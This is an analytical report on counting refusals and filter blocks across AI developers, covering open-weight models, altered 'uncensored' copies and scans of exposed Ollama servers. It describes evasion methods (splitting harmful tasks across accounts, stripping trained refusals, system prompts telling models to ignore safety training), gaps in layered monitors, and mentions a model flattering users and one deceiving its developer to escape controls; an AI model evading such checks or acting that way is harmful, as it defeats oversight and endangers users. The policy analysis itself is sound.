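# Demands on AI safeguards that leave no record, and what they do to industry-wide counts

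## What a demand on an AI safeguard is and what it takes to count one

AI safeguards are measures that stop or limit harmful use or behaviour, such as a model's trained refusals, filters that screen prompts and answers, and bans on abusive accounts. A demand is one occasion on which a safeguard has to act, whether or not it succeeds. The idea comes from process safety, the branch of engineering that aims to prevent leaks, fires and explosions at refineries and chemical plants. Plants count how often a relief valve or an automatic shutdown has to operate, because frequent demands signal trouble even when nobody gets hurt. A similar count for AI, summed over all developers, would measure how often people attempt what the safeguards exist to stop.

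Suppose that in October 2024 someone asks ChatGPT for a picture of Kamala Harris, then a candidate for US president. ChatGPT refuses, because OpenAI has set it to reject requests for images of real people, including politicians. If OpenAI keeps some record of the refusal, an analyst can count it with the others. After the election, OpenAI published an estimate that ChatGPT had rejected over 250,000 requests for images of Harris, Donald Trump, JD Vance, Joe Biden and Tim Walz in the month before Election Day (Desmarais, 2024, Euronews).

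A demand record is the stored trace of such a refusal, and it need not contain the prompt. A demand count is the number of these records in a given period, for one developer or the whole industry. OpenAI's figure is a demand count for one developer, one kind of request and one month. We can't tell from it how common such requests were without knowing the exposure, which is the amount of use in which demands could have arisen. Exposure can be measured in requests, sessions or tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The demand rate is the number of demands divided by exposure. If users had made 100 million image requests that month (an invented figure), the rate would be 2,500 refusals per million requests. With a billion requests, it would be 250 per million. The rate also depends on the unit of exposure. An AI agent working overnight may send thousands of requests within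 one session, so a single block gives a much higher rate per session than per request.

Coverage is the share of all exposure, or of all demands, that a count captures. These two shares can differ widely because people planning something harmful have a reason to choose services that keep no records.

Even the numerator is uncertain. A user who rewords one request six times can be refused six times, so 250,000 refusals may represent fewer than 250,000 people, or even fewer than 250,000 distinct attempts. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the same problem as unsolved for AI incidents, where it is unclear whether a recurring failure is one incident or many.

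### What refineries count, and what they publish

*Process Safety Metrics* (2018), a guide from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), gives examples of demands. One is a pressure relief valve opening at its set point. Another is a compressor shutting down because liquid has risen too high in the vessel that feeds it. A demand also occurs when the pressure reaches the set point but the valve stays shut. For mechanical shutdown systems, the guide counts each valid shutdown signal as a demand, whether or not the device responds.

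That rule is harder to apply to AI. A plant can record a demand that its valve missed, because a separate gauge shows the pressure. A classifier, the automated system that labels a prompt, an output or a run of activity as harmful or not, often serves as both gauge and valve, so a harmful prompt that it misses leaves nothing to show that it should have acted. The words "valid signal" also keep false alarms out of the plant's count, whereas a raw tally of AI blocks includes a chemistry student's homework question that tripped the filter.

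The wish to compare plants led to a standard. After the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, the US Chemical Safety Board, a federal investigative agency, asked the American Petroleum Institute (API) and the steelworkers' union to develop common indicators, some for nationwide public reporting and some for use at individual sites. API's *Recommended Practice 754*, first released in 2010 and now in its third edition, sorts the indicators into four tiers.

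| Tier | What falls in it | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with the gravest consequences, such as a death or fire damage above $100,000 | Nationwide public reporting |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences, such as a recordable injury or fire damage above $2,500 | Nationwide public reporting |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems that stopped short of those consequences, including demands | Internal use at the site or company |
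| 4 | The site's own discipline, such as training completed and inspections done | Internal use at the site or company |

Demands on safety systems therefore fall in Tier 3, which companies track internally. API's annual survey of US refineries and petrochemical plants collects only Tier 1 and Tier 2 events, according to a briefing on the standard (API, 2024). A relief valve opening can still count in these public tiers if the discharge exceeds a threshold quantity and has a consequence such as a site evacuation. The record of an ordinary demand, in which the valve works and nothing else happens, stays within the company.

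The industry that supplied the idea does not add up demands across companies in its main survey, because API considers Tier 3 and Tier 4 indicators too specific to each facility for industry-wide benchmarking. In testimony on the standard, Keim told the Chemical Safety Board that an indicator can be used to compare organisations only if its definition is precise enough for all of them to apply it consistently. Besides a consistent definition, API requires enough data, a normalisation factor and a fairly stable pool of reporting companies before it treats an indicator as statistically valid. For the public tiers, the normalisation factor is working time, and the rate is the number of events per 200,000 hours worked, roughly what a hundred full-time employees work in a year.

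AI developers would have plenty of data, but nobody appears to have settled the definition of a demand or the unit of exposure. A strict filter also blocks more than a lax one on the same traffic, so a ranking by number of blocks would make the more careful developer look like the one with the bigger problem. CCPS describes a similar problem in plants. Many near misses, or a growing number of them, can warn of a worse accident, but a rise just after a company starts a reporting programme is a good sign, because staff have begun to notice and report what they used to let pass.

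Demands on safeguards may be easier to count consistently across AI companies than across refineries. Refineries differ in what they process and at what temperatures and pressures, while the large AI developers sell broadly similar services and worry about similar dangers. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that the safety frameworks of twelve developers cover similar risks with slight variations, though they grade those risks differently. AI companies might therefore be able to share a definition of one class of demand, such as blocked requests for help with cyberattacks, in a way that refineries can't for demands on their equipment. Testing this conjecture would take a trial among several developers.

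### Four conditions for a countable demand

A demand is counted only if a safeguard was in place, the safeguard detected something, a system stored the event, and the record reached someone who could add it to the others. Each of these requirements excludes some demands.

A demand can occur only where there is a safeguard to act. If someone downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, strips out its trained refusals and asks it on a home computer for working ransomware, no safeguard is left to act. Strictly speaking, no demand has occurred, although the same misuse would have produced one on a guarded service.

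Detection fails in a different way when a user splits a harmful task across several requests. For example, a user might ask for a file-encryption routine on Monday and, from another account, a way to copy files between machines on Tuesday, then combine the two into ransomware. Each request looks like ordinary programming. Bengio and colleagues list breaking a request into smaller steps among the methods people use to get harmful outputs past current safeguards. Only someone who examines several requests, sessions or accounts together can see such cross-request misuse.

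Large providers do try to look at more than one request at a time. Sidhu and colleagues describe a layered arrangement:

- Fast classifiers screen prompts and outputs as they pass.
- Slower and more thorough classifiers then re-examine what the fast ones flagged, a flag being a classifier's mark of possible misuse.
- Offline monitors go through aggregated logs at intervals, looking for what the real-time classifiers could not detect.

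Having three layers helps detection but makes counting harder, because one piece of misuse can leave a flag at each layer, perhaps days apart. Unless the provider links those flags, it counts the same demand three times. The layers also don't catch everything. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of production incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, had reported 38.3% of the cases. Presumably nobody was trying to hide those faults, so misuse that someone is trying to hide should be harder to detect, though the study does not measure that.

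A demand can also be lost at the storage stage. When a chatbot declines to explain how to make a nerve agent, it may be refusing because of its training, without any filter having fired. The conversation log then stores the refusal as ordinary text, like any other answer. Under a zero data retention agreement, the provider deletes the conversation once it has processed the request. If no program labels the refusal before the conversation is deleted, no record of it remains.

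A record may also exist but never reach the developer. For example, a hospital buys access to a model through a cloud platform, the platform's filter blocks an employee's request, and the log entry stays in the hospital's own account. Sidhu and colleagues point out that signals of harm are scattered among cloud providers, partner companies and the businesses that build on a model, and that none of them sees all the signals. Bengio and colleagues likewise find that these parties share little information with each other, and that developers vary widely in how much they share about their safeguards and monitoring.

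Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety frameworks of eleven developers. Six explicitly described monitoring model outputs, and the other five mentioned it only ambiguously or in general terms. An outsider could not tell from those five frameworks what output records there are to ask for. The developers may well monitor more than they describe, as the survey covered only what they state in public.

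### The prompt and the fact of the block

A record that a safeguard acted can give the time, the model, the safeguard, the category of harm and the action taken without including any of the prompt. Much of the difficulty with storage comes from treating this record and the user's text as one item, to keep or delete together. API's survey form for plants is similar, with fields for the date of the event, the process unit, the material, the type of equipment, the consequences and up to three causal factors. OpenAI also published its election figure without disclosing anyone's prompt.

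When a record leaves out the content, nobody can check later whether the filter was right, so false alarms stay in the count permanently. Investigators also lose much of what they would need to piece together misuse spread over many requests. Sidhu and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which keeping less user data leaves less detail for tracing how an incident came about.

An event record can be sensitive even without the prompt, for example if it shows that a named law firm triggered a bioweapons filter on a given afternoon. Pseudonyms and aggregation reduce this risk but don't remove it, and Sidhu and colleagues cite research on attacks that recover sensitive information from data protected in these ways. Reporting only a monthly total for each category of harm exposes customers least, but it also gives an auditor the least to work with.

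### Whether anyone counts across the industry

No industry-wide count of demands on AI safeguards, or formal proposal for one, has come to light. Existing schemes and most proposals cover incidents, and they mostly take harm as their starting point.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) found that by November 2025 only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted incident reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI. The EU's "serious incidents" include deaths, serious damage to property and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. California's "critical safety incidents" also largely involve harm, but they include a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A filter that prevents harm by blocking a request for malware would ordinarily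 trigger neither duty. China's 2023 rules come closer by requiring companies to report illegal content to the government, but such a report is not a count of how often a filter stopped that content. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argued for a system that aggregates developers' and users' reports of incidents after deployment.

Near-miss reporting is the practice most similar to counting demands. Wei and Heim define a near miss as an event that could have resulted in harm but did not, and CCPS explicitly classifies demands on safety systems as near misses. An AI reporting scheme based on the CCPS plant definition would therefore count blocked requests, potentially in enormous numbers. Sidhu and colleagues report that AI has no widely adopted equivalent of the near-miss surveillance found in older high-risk industries.

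Governments have built few systems that could receive such reports. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries on public information up to 31 August 2026 and found relatively stable arrangements for incident reporting and near-miss sharing in six. The assessment covers general readiness in a sample of countries, so it does not show that any of the six collects reports of demands. For now, a demand becomes public when a developer decides to publish a figure, as OpenAI did in 2024, using its own definition of a refusal and its own choice of period.

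## Open-weight models run on the user's own hardware

In August 2025 OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI does not offer the model in ChatGPT or through its paid interface for software developers. According to its help pages, the model runs on "infrastructure you control, or through hosting providers". When people run it on their own machines, no outside company handles their requests, so a safeguard can act many times a day without anyone else finding out.

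### The path of a request

A user first downloads the model's parameters, or weights, usually from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. According to OpenAI's model card, gpt-oss-120b fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Few households own a data-centre chip of that size, such as Nvidia's H100, but many university labs and companies do. The smaller gpt-oss-20b needs only 16 gigabytes and can run on a good home computer.

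Programs such as Ollama, LM Studio and vLLM load the weights and run the model on the user's own computer. If the user asks for working ransomware, the computer can process the prompt and display the answer without an internet connection. OpenAI doesn't see the prompt, and Hugging Face's involvement ended with the download. If the user has connected the model to a web browser, which gpt-oss can operate, the sites it visits may log the visits, but they won't see the conversation that led to them.

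On ChatGPT, the same prompt would go to OpenAI's servers, where a filter could block it and OpenAI could log the event. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a closed developer can check who its customers are, monitor for misuse and enforce its rules because requests pass through an interface it controls. It can also withdraw a faulty model. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively and encourage self-harm, OpenAI returned to the previous version. OpenAI can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, because nobody can recall the copies already in circulation. For the same reason, a developer that wanted to count refusals could add a way to do so only in new releases, and users could keep the old ones.

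Companies that publish open models acknowledge the problem. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists "loss of visibility for developers" first among misuse risks. Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, produced the framework jointly. Z.AI has a commercial interest in open release, which makes its admission somewhat more credible. The framework also concludes that indirect signals, such as patterns of abuse on comparable closed services, can reveal kinds of misuse but can't fully make up for the lost visibility.

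A developer can monitor how people use an open-weight model for a while by hosting it before releasing the weights. In August 2026, Z.AI gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3 first, then offered wider access through its own interface, and held back the full weights until it had finished its safety evaluations. While a model is hosted, its developer can count refusals and blocks as a closed provider can. The resulting demand rate might serve as a rough forecast for the released model, but it would probably be too low, since people who don't want their requests recorded have a reason to wait for the download.

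### Intact, altered and hosted copies

Whether the ransomware request produces a demand depends on which copy of the model receives it.

| Copy | Safeguards in place | Demand? | Who could hold a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact, on the user's machine | The model's trained refusals | Yes | The user alone |
| Altered to drop its safeguards, on the user's machine | None | No, although the misuse is real | The user alone, and only of the conversation |
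| Hosted by a company for others | Trained refusals, if intact, and any filter the host adds | Yes, if either safeguard remains | The host, and any intermediary |

If the copy's safeguards are intact, the model declines and the refusal appears on the user's screen. The safeguard has handled a real demand just as it would have on ChatGPT, but no count will include that demand.

Some copies are neither clearly intact nor clearly altered. Tse and colleagues point to research in which further training on ordinary, harmless data unintentionally weakened a model's refusals. An insurer that adapts gpt-oss-120b to its own claims letters could end up with a model that refuses less often. The same questions from its staff might then trigger fewer demands, and an analyst who saw only the falling count could mistake it for better behaviour.

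Other people remove the safeguards on purpose. Casper and colleagues report that anyone who has the model can trivially disable separate filters, and that someone determined can also remove the refusals trained into the weights. Users don't need the skill to do this themselves because, as Tse and colleagues note, one professional team can strip a model's safeguards and republish it for ordinary users to download. Misuse of such a copy produces no demand on safeguards. Whether that misuse belongs in a demand count at all is discussed later, along with how the gaps affect an industry-wide figure.

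Losing safeguards matters more for some models than for others. Bengio and colleagues recount that OpenAI retrained gpt-oss for harmful purposes and reported that the resulting versions did not reach OpenAI's thresholds for high capability. OpenAI was assessing its own product, and its finding doesn't apply to the stronger open models that other companies have released since.

Developers can filter hazardous material out of an open model's training data so that the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues cite a finding that this can resist hostile retraining ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, although Casper and colleagues note that one attempt to apply such filtering to gpt-oss proved ineffective. A successfully filtered model may try to answer a question about a dangerous pathogen and get it wrong. Because the model doesn't refuse and no filter is triggered,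 there is no event to count. If developers come to rely more on filtered data, demand counts could fall while protection improves.

Hosted copies are the most promising for a count. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to model providers, lists several companies that host gpt-oss-120b and picks one for each request based on whether the user prefers low price, high speed or a balance of the two. A request can therefore pass through both OpenRouter's systems and the host's, and either company could record it. OpenRouter also publishes the model's token volume and request traffic over time, which provides a public measure of exposure for this small part of the model's use.

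To count demands, someone would also have to label the model's own refusals and make sure that the intermediary and the host didn't both report the same one. OpenAI is not part of this chain, so it would have to ask the hosts for their figures. A user blocked by one host can take the same request to a host with laxer rules or download the model.

### What the download figures measure

When a model runs on private hardware, the download is usually the only event that leaves a public trace. Casper and colleagues report over 3 million downloads of gpt-oss-120b a month from Hugging Face. A copy of OpenAI's page for the model, apparently from March 2026, shows 4,624,125 in the preceding month, but it comes from a mirror site and is less trustworthy than the original page. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of open-model adoption, lists 37.8 million total downloads of gpt-oss-120b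 and 68.3 million of gpt-oss-20b by 23 May 2026. The total for gpt-oss-120b averages just under 4 million a month over the nine and a half months since its release, which is consistent with the other two figures.

Lambert and Brand count any request to the server that holds the model's files as a download, so these figures don't measure the number of users. Some requests come from bots, and others from automated software tests that fetch the same model repeatedly. The figures can also understate use, because a company can download the weights once, copy them to its own servers and answer millions of prompts from ten thousand employees. Copies from other sites, such as ModelScope, don't appear in the Hugging Face figures.

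Repackaged versions also make total downloads harder to count. An early ranking on Hugging Face showed about 2.4 million downloads for OpenAI's two official releases and another 1.5 million for three versions that LM Studio's community and a company called Unsloth AI had converted to other formats. Counting only OpenAI's own pages would have missed more than a third of the downloads among those five. LM Studio's *gpt oss 120b* (2025) page separately lists 2 million downloads of the larger model. Some of these may also appear in Hugging Face's figures, so adding the two could count some downloads twice.

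Lambert and Brand argue that downloads are a good guide to use because all the usage data they could find correlate strongly with them. That seems fair for broad trends, such as the shift from American to Chinese models in 2025, but downloads and use can diverge widely for individual models. By March 2026 Meta's Llama family had 476 million cumulative downloads, the second-highest total of any family, yet it had been missing from OpenRouter's monthly lists of the ten busiest open models since August 2025. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, by contrast, accounted for 27.2% of the tokens in those lists within about a month of its release in December 2025, without a matching rise in downloads. OpenRouter also handles hosted traffic, so a correlation between its data and downloads can't show how much people use the copies on their own machines.

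### The open share of AI use

To estimate how much of the industry a count leaves out, an analyst would start with the share of AI use that runs on open models. Lambert and Brand's data don't include that share. They report that Chinese models had 72.7% of tokens in January 2026, but their total covers only the ten most-used open models on OpenRouter that month. It excludes closed models such as ChatGPT's, so the figure can't be used to work out open models' share of all AI use.

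A split of hosted traffic between open and closed models would be more useful, but it would still leave out local requests. OpenRouter's customers may also differ from companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Google, so even a good figure from one intermediary would need checking against others.

Lambert and Brand give no share for enterprise use either, and any estimate would depend on what the survey measured. A survey of spending on model providers would miss a bank that ran gpt-oss-120b on its own chips, because the bank would pay no provider. A survey that counted companies using any open model would give a firm with one abandoned trial the same weight as a firm that sends millions of prompts a day. The most relevant number for a demand count is how many requests or tokens companies process on their own hardware, and only those companies have that data.

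### How many altered models there are

In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) estimated that Hugging Face held some 7,000 models that their makers had explicitly altered to lack safeguards. He got the number by searching the site for two words that people commonly use to advertise such models. Casper and colleagues also refer to thousands of altered text models.

A search of this kind counts listings by name. It doesn't test whether each model complies with harmful requests, and it can count the same altered model several times if people have repackaged it for different programs. It misses models whose names don't reveal the alteration and those that never leave a private computer. It also doesn't show how often people use the models. One popular altered model could receive more harmful requests than the other 6,999 combined, or most of them could go unused. The figure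 does establish that altered models are plentiful and easy to find, so misuse without a demand is more than a theoretical possibility.

Casper cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child sexual abuse imagery, as observing that offenders favour open models because they run offline on the user's device, with few opportunities for moderation. This evidence concerns image generators, not text models like gpt-oss, and comes from one especially grave kind of crime. It still supports the suspicion that misuse is disproportionately common in the use that an industry-wide count can't include.

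### How far open models trail closed ones

The missing records would matter less if open models were far weaker than closed ones, because the most dangerous requests would then have to go to a closed provider. Bengio and colleagues put open models less than a year behind closed ones as of February 2026, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from 39 benchmarks into one scale. Casper and colleagues cite a lag of 6 to 12 months, based on somewhat older estimates.

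These figures measure the delay before an open model matches an earlier closed model's test scores. They don't measure how many people use either, and the delay for a specific skill, such as finding software flaws, may differ from the delay for general ability. Taken at face value, they imply that help now available only from a closed model, whose filters can log each blocked request, will be available from a downloaded model in about a year. A developer's count of blocked requests for that kind of help might then fall because the people making them had switched to models on their own machines.

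Hardware requirements slow this movement. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to be concentrated among well-resourced groups, because serving and adapting these models takes substantial computing power and expertise. Consistent with this, about 75% of the downloads Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with under 10 billion parameters, far fewer than the 117 billion in gpt-oss-120b.

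### What openness gives in return

People often choose a local model because it involves no outside party. A hospital can use one to summarise patient notes without sending them to a technology company. Bengio and colleagues count this control over sensitive data among the benefits of open weights, and OpenAI recommends gpt-oss to customers who have to keep their data in a particular place. Local models also work where the internet connection is poor or missing. Tse and colleagues add that security teams can run them on their own systems while responding to an attack, without depending on a provider. Any scheme that reported every local prompt to a central body would remove most of these advantages.

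Open weights also allow scrutiny that closed services restrict. Outside researchers can examine a model's internal workings, test its developer's claims and attack it with the tools a criminal would use. They may find flaws that the developer missed. Bengio and colleagues judge that for models too weak to be dangerous, the benefits of open release may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk decision-makers will accept.

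For safeguards, this scrutiny partly makes up for the missing records. Anyone can put a thousand harmful requests to an intact copy of gpt-oss-120b and publish the share it refuses. Unlike a demand count, though, this test can't show how often users make such requests. Similarly, testing a relief valve on a bench shows how reliably it opens when it should, but not how often the pressure in a working plant rises high enough to open it.

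### Local logs and self-reporting

A log may well exist on the user's own machine. A chat program that lets people reopen old conversations has to store them, and a program that serves a whole office can log every request. The software and its settings determine what is kept, and the person who controls the machine can usually delete it. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss-120b gives the commands for starting the model in several programs and contains no request for a log or report. The model's Apache 2.0 licence doesn't require one. A stored conversation might help the police if they seized the computer, but it won't be included in an industry-wide count while it stays on that machine.

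An organisation that runs a model for its staff, such as the hospital, could route all their prompts through one program that labels them with a classifier and keeps event records without the text. It could then report its demand rate each month without the patient notes or the prompts leaving the building.

The software for this exists. OpenAI publishes two open-weight classifiers, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, which judge a prompt against a written policy that the user supplies. If many organisations ran the same classifier with the same policy, they would share a working definition of a demand, which the industry otherwise lacks. Few organisations seem to have adopted the classifiers so far. A copy of OpenAI's Hugging Face page from April 2026 shows 42,900 downloads for the smaller one and 50,400 for the larger. If those are monthly figures, their total is about 2%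 of the March downloads for gpt-oss-120b alone. Other developers offer classifiers too, so these figures don't show how many organisations filter their local models.

Nobody appears to require such reports. Tse and colleagues argue that companies that adapt, host or deploy open models each need their own governance processes, because the developer's controls don't transfer with the weights. They also describe an EU rule under which a company that changes a model significantly enough becomes its legal provider. Providers of models that pose systemic risk must report serious incidents, but they don't ordinarily have to report blocked requests.

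Voluntary reports would come from an unrepresentative group. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, wrote in a post after the White House's October 2023 order on AI that oversight of open models depends on the transparency of their users, and that malicious users won't be transparent. The hospital's employees also know that their employer can see what they type, so their demand rate would be a poor guide to that of anonymous people at home, some of whom use altered models that produce no demands at all. The rate would be more useful for comparing similar organisations. If thirty hospitals ran the same classifier under the same policy and one had ten times the rate of the others, that hospital would have good reason to find out why.

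## The 2026 scan of exposed Ollama servers and other outside measures of local use

An organisation that logs its own local models can decide whether to share the figures. Some owners have unintentionally given outsiders a partial view by leaving the computer that runs their model open to the internet. In January 2026 two cybersecurity companies, SentinelOne (through its research arm, SentinelLABS) and Censys, published a survey of such computers called *Silent Brothers*.

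### What the scanners could read

The survey looked for Ollama, a free program that downloads open-weight models and runs them on the user's hardware. By default, Ollama answers only requests from the same machine. To reach the model from a second computer, the owner can change one setting, but Ollama then accepts requests from any network that can reach it, which may include the whole internet. The program doesn't require a login. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* that anyone who finds an open server can therefore list its models, run them and add new ones.

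The company Censys scans the internet and records which machines answer and how. Over 293 days, roughly March to December 2025, its scanners logged 7.23 million observations of 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries. China had about 30% of the hosts and the United States just over 20%, according to TechInformed. From each host the researchers could read the names, sizes and formats of the installed models and a short description of their capabilities. Some hosts also exposed their system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model before any user writes to it.

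Each observation records one time the scanner found a host. About 13% of the hosts, or some 23,000, turned up more than 100 times each and account for nearly 76% of all observations, while 36% turned up only once. SentinelLABS attributes most of the "activity" to the persistent core, but activity here means appearances in the scan, not prompts answered. A server that sat idle for ten months with its port open would rank near the top, well above one that answered ten thousand prompts but was exposed for only an afternoon.

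More than 48% of the hosts advertised tool calling, which lets a model run code or operate other software as well as write text. A missing safeguard could do more damage on such a host, because a harmful request could lead to an action, such as a break-in attempt. But the figure comes from the description that each host returns on request, and a model that supports tools may have none connected.

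Most of the machines ran small models. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, found on 26% of hosts, and the leading families were Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2. The survey therefore provides little evidence about how people use the strongest open models.

### How many open servers there are

Other counts of open Ollama servers are far lower. According to TechInformed, Cisco found more than 1,100 in 2025 using Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. The Stack reported that the security company Trend Micro counted more than 10,000 for the first half of that year. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) reports the results of a one-day snapshot from September 2025. Cornelißen describes the scan behind the newest count, by the security company Rapid7.

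| Who counted | When | Open Ollama servers | Kind of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | 2025 | More than 1,100 | Shodan search |
| Trend Micro | First half of 2025 | More than 10,000 | Servers with no login |
| Censys | One day in September 2025 | 21,100, or 10,600 without likely decoys | Snapshot |
| SentinelLABS and Censys | 293 days | 175,108 | Every host seen at least once |
| Rapid7 | 10 November 2026 | 7,675 | Snapshot |

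The counts differ in large part because they cover different lengths of time. The 7.23 million observations over 293 days average about 24,700 a day. If the scanner logged each host about once a day, which SentinelLABS does not state, then roughly that many hosts were visible on a typical day, close to the 21,100 in the Censys snapshot. The cumulative total may also count some machines twice, because home internet providers often change a customer's address, and a scanner that identifies hosts by address would record the same computer as a new host.

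Honeypots, fake servers that security researchers set up to attract intruders and record what they do, also inflate the counts. Over half the hosts in the September snapshot sat in one Amazon network. More than 70% of those ran 49 or more services, while no host at Hetzner, the next-largest provider, ran more than 26. Censys took this as a sign of honeypots and excluded every host with more than 45 services, which halved its total. *Silent Brothers* does not mention a similar filter. If its data includes honeypots, they probably make up a larger share of the persistent core than of all hosts, since a honeypot is of little use when switched off.

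These figures show no clear trend. *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* (Underhill, 2026) reports that increase over nine months for exposed AI tools in general, but Rapid7's count of Ollama servers in November 2026 is lower than the filtered Censys count from fourteen months earlier. Rapid7 also found the most servers in Germany, which came behind China and the United States in the SentinelLABS survey. Ollama servers are only some of the AI systems that people leave exposed. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) describes a Mysterium VPN search that found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints of various kinds, only 2% of which required a login.

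### What the 7.5% is a share of

The January study's best-known figure, 7.5% for deployments that could enable harm, does not appear in *Silent Brothers*. It comes from Newsmax's *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters article. According to Reuters, the researchers could see system prompts for roughly a quarter of the models they observed, and they judged that 7.5% of those could potentially enable harmful activity. That is about 1.9% of all the models observed. The share among the other three-quarters is unknown.

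The study doesn't support applying the 7.5% figure to all 175,108 hosts, which would give about 13,000 suspicious servers. Operators whose prompts are visible may differ from those whose prompts are hidden. The percentage also refers to models, not hosts, and the average observation found three or four models on one host. "Could potentially enable" is a loose test, and without published criteria an outsider can't tell what passed it.

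SentinelLABS found at least 201 hosts, about 0.1% of the total, using standardised "uncensored" prompts that tell the model to disregard its safety training. It calls this a lower bound because it could find only prompts that the hosts returned. The count can also miss models whose weights someone has edited to remove refusals, since those models don't need such a prompt.

Some summaries report these configurations as actual crimes. OECD's *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, has an AI-generated summary that says hackers are exploiting thousands of models for scams, phishing and child sexual abuse material. The researchers documented that criminals could use the servers this way. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne told Reuters that some of the use was "obviously criminal", and he may well be right,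 but neither the Reuters article nor *Silent Brothers* gives a figure for criminal use.

### Configurations and demands

The scan did not capture any user requests, so it could not capture refusals. It also did not measure how much the models were used, because an open port does not show how many requests or tokens a model has handled.

In its 2025 snapshot, Censys also asked the models on each of the 10,600 servers two harmless questions, "What is your purpose?" and "Could you remind me what your prompt is?" About 1,500 servers answered at least one. Sending harmful questions this way would only test the safeguards, which anyone can do on their own copy of a model, and it would use strangers' computers without their permission.

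The decoy servers that distort the host count are also the machines best placed to record real demands. A honeypot running a model with its safeguards intact could log each prompt an intruder sends and each refusal, which would give a proper demand rate for people who look for open servers. Neither write-up gives such figures.

### Which way the selection biases an estimate

The scan underestimates how many people run models locally. Ollama is closed to outside connections by default, and a scanner can't detect a correctly configured copy on a laptop or most models running in other programs. Decoys and changing addresses inflate the count, but only within the small part of local use that a scanner can reach. A growing count could also mean that owners have become more careless while local use stayed flat.

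The share of harmful use is harder to judge, because open servers attract strangers. The Hacker News describes Operation Bizarre Bazaar, the company Pillar Security's name for a campaign in which criminals scan for open Ollama servers and similar systems, check how well they respond and resell access at a discount. Rapid7 found signs of outside access in the model lists of 4,209 of its 7,675 servers, or 54.8%. For example, 1,817 servers had models loaded from a bare internet address. SentinelLABS points out that the intruder pays nothing while the owner pays for the electricity. An open server therefore probably receives a higher proportion of harmful requests than a closed one in a hospital or a family home.

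A requester who has hijacked someone else's server is also not a local user in the ordinary sense, because he doesn't control the hardware. The unwitting owner might even hold a log of his requests. Strangers can also add models, so an intruder may have written a suspicious system prompt, and the 7.5% is therefore not a clean measure of what owners intend.

The opposite bias comes from technically skilled people who mean to do harm. An offender who chose a local model to avoid leaving records has good reason to keep the port closed, and if he does, the scan misses his requests. The exposed servers probably overstate the rate of misuse among ordinary local users, but they miss the cases of determined misuse that matter most. No published data would let an analyst determine whether these errors cancel out, and I see no good reason to assume they do.

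### Borrowing from services that keep records

Other ways of estimating local misuse start from systems where someone can see the requests. Tse and colleagues suggest inferring what people do with downloaded models from abuse on comparable closed systems. Closed providers have reported criminal groups and state-backed hackers using their platforms for spam, phishing and network break-ins. If a provider starts blocking requests for a new kind of phone scam, people are probably sending them to downloaded models too.

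Estimating the quantity of local misuse, and not just its kinds, also requires the rate at which a closed service blocks requests and the total number of local requests. If a closed service blocked 250 requests per million and local models handled 4 billion requests a month (both figures invented), the estimate would be a million local demands a month. But nobody knows the real number of local requests, and the closed service's rate may not apply to local use. It could be too high for a hospital that summarises patient notes and far too low for people who switched to local models after a provider banned them. A wave of bans could even move the estimate in the wrong direction, because the closed service would see less abuse just as local models received more. Nobody appears to have published such an estimate.

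Tse and colleagues also recommend shared early warning, in which developers, hosts and security teams would tell each other about misuse as they find it. This would record only the misuse that members notice. A bank that traces a phishing campaign to an altered Llama model can warn others, but when a person asks a model at home for the same emails and it refuses, members have nothing to report. The number of warnings also depends on how many members look for misuse and how willing they are to report it, so it is a poor numerator for a rate.

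Even a good warning may not reach anyone who can act on it. SentinelLABS could not classify the network type of 19% of its hosts, and it notes that the usual means of shutting down an abused server often don't exist in home networks. Tse and colleagues propose shared warning for open models but cite no working example. The OECD's monitor gathers incidents from many countries, but its entry on the Ollama study shows how easily such a collection can record a risk as a harm.

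### Tracing models and their outputs

The publication of altered models is easier to monitor than their use. Monitoring publication measures supply: how many altered models there are, which models they derive from and, if someone tests them, what they will do. Casper's count of some 7,000 openly advertised altered models is a simple measure of this kind. A fuller one would test the models, but Casper and colleagues report that platforms such as Hugging Face struggle to identify and remove those that break their rules because there are so many models and their designs vary.

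Researchers can also use heritage inference to work out a model's ancestry from its weights. Comparing two models takes little compute, but Casper and colleagues estimate that tracing the ancestry of the models on a platform like Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of comparisons, with potentially thousands of new models arriving each day. Most methods assume that a model has one parent, so they handle merged models badly, and someone who wants to hide a model's origin can try to defeat them. Even a complete record of ancestry would omit usage and private copies, as Casper's count does.

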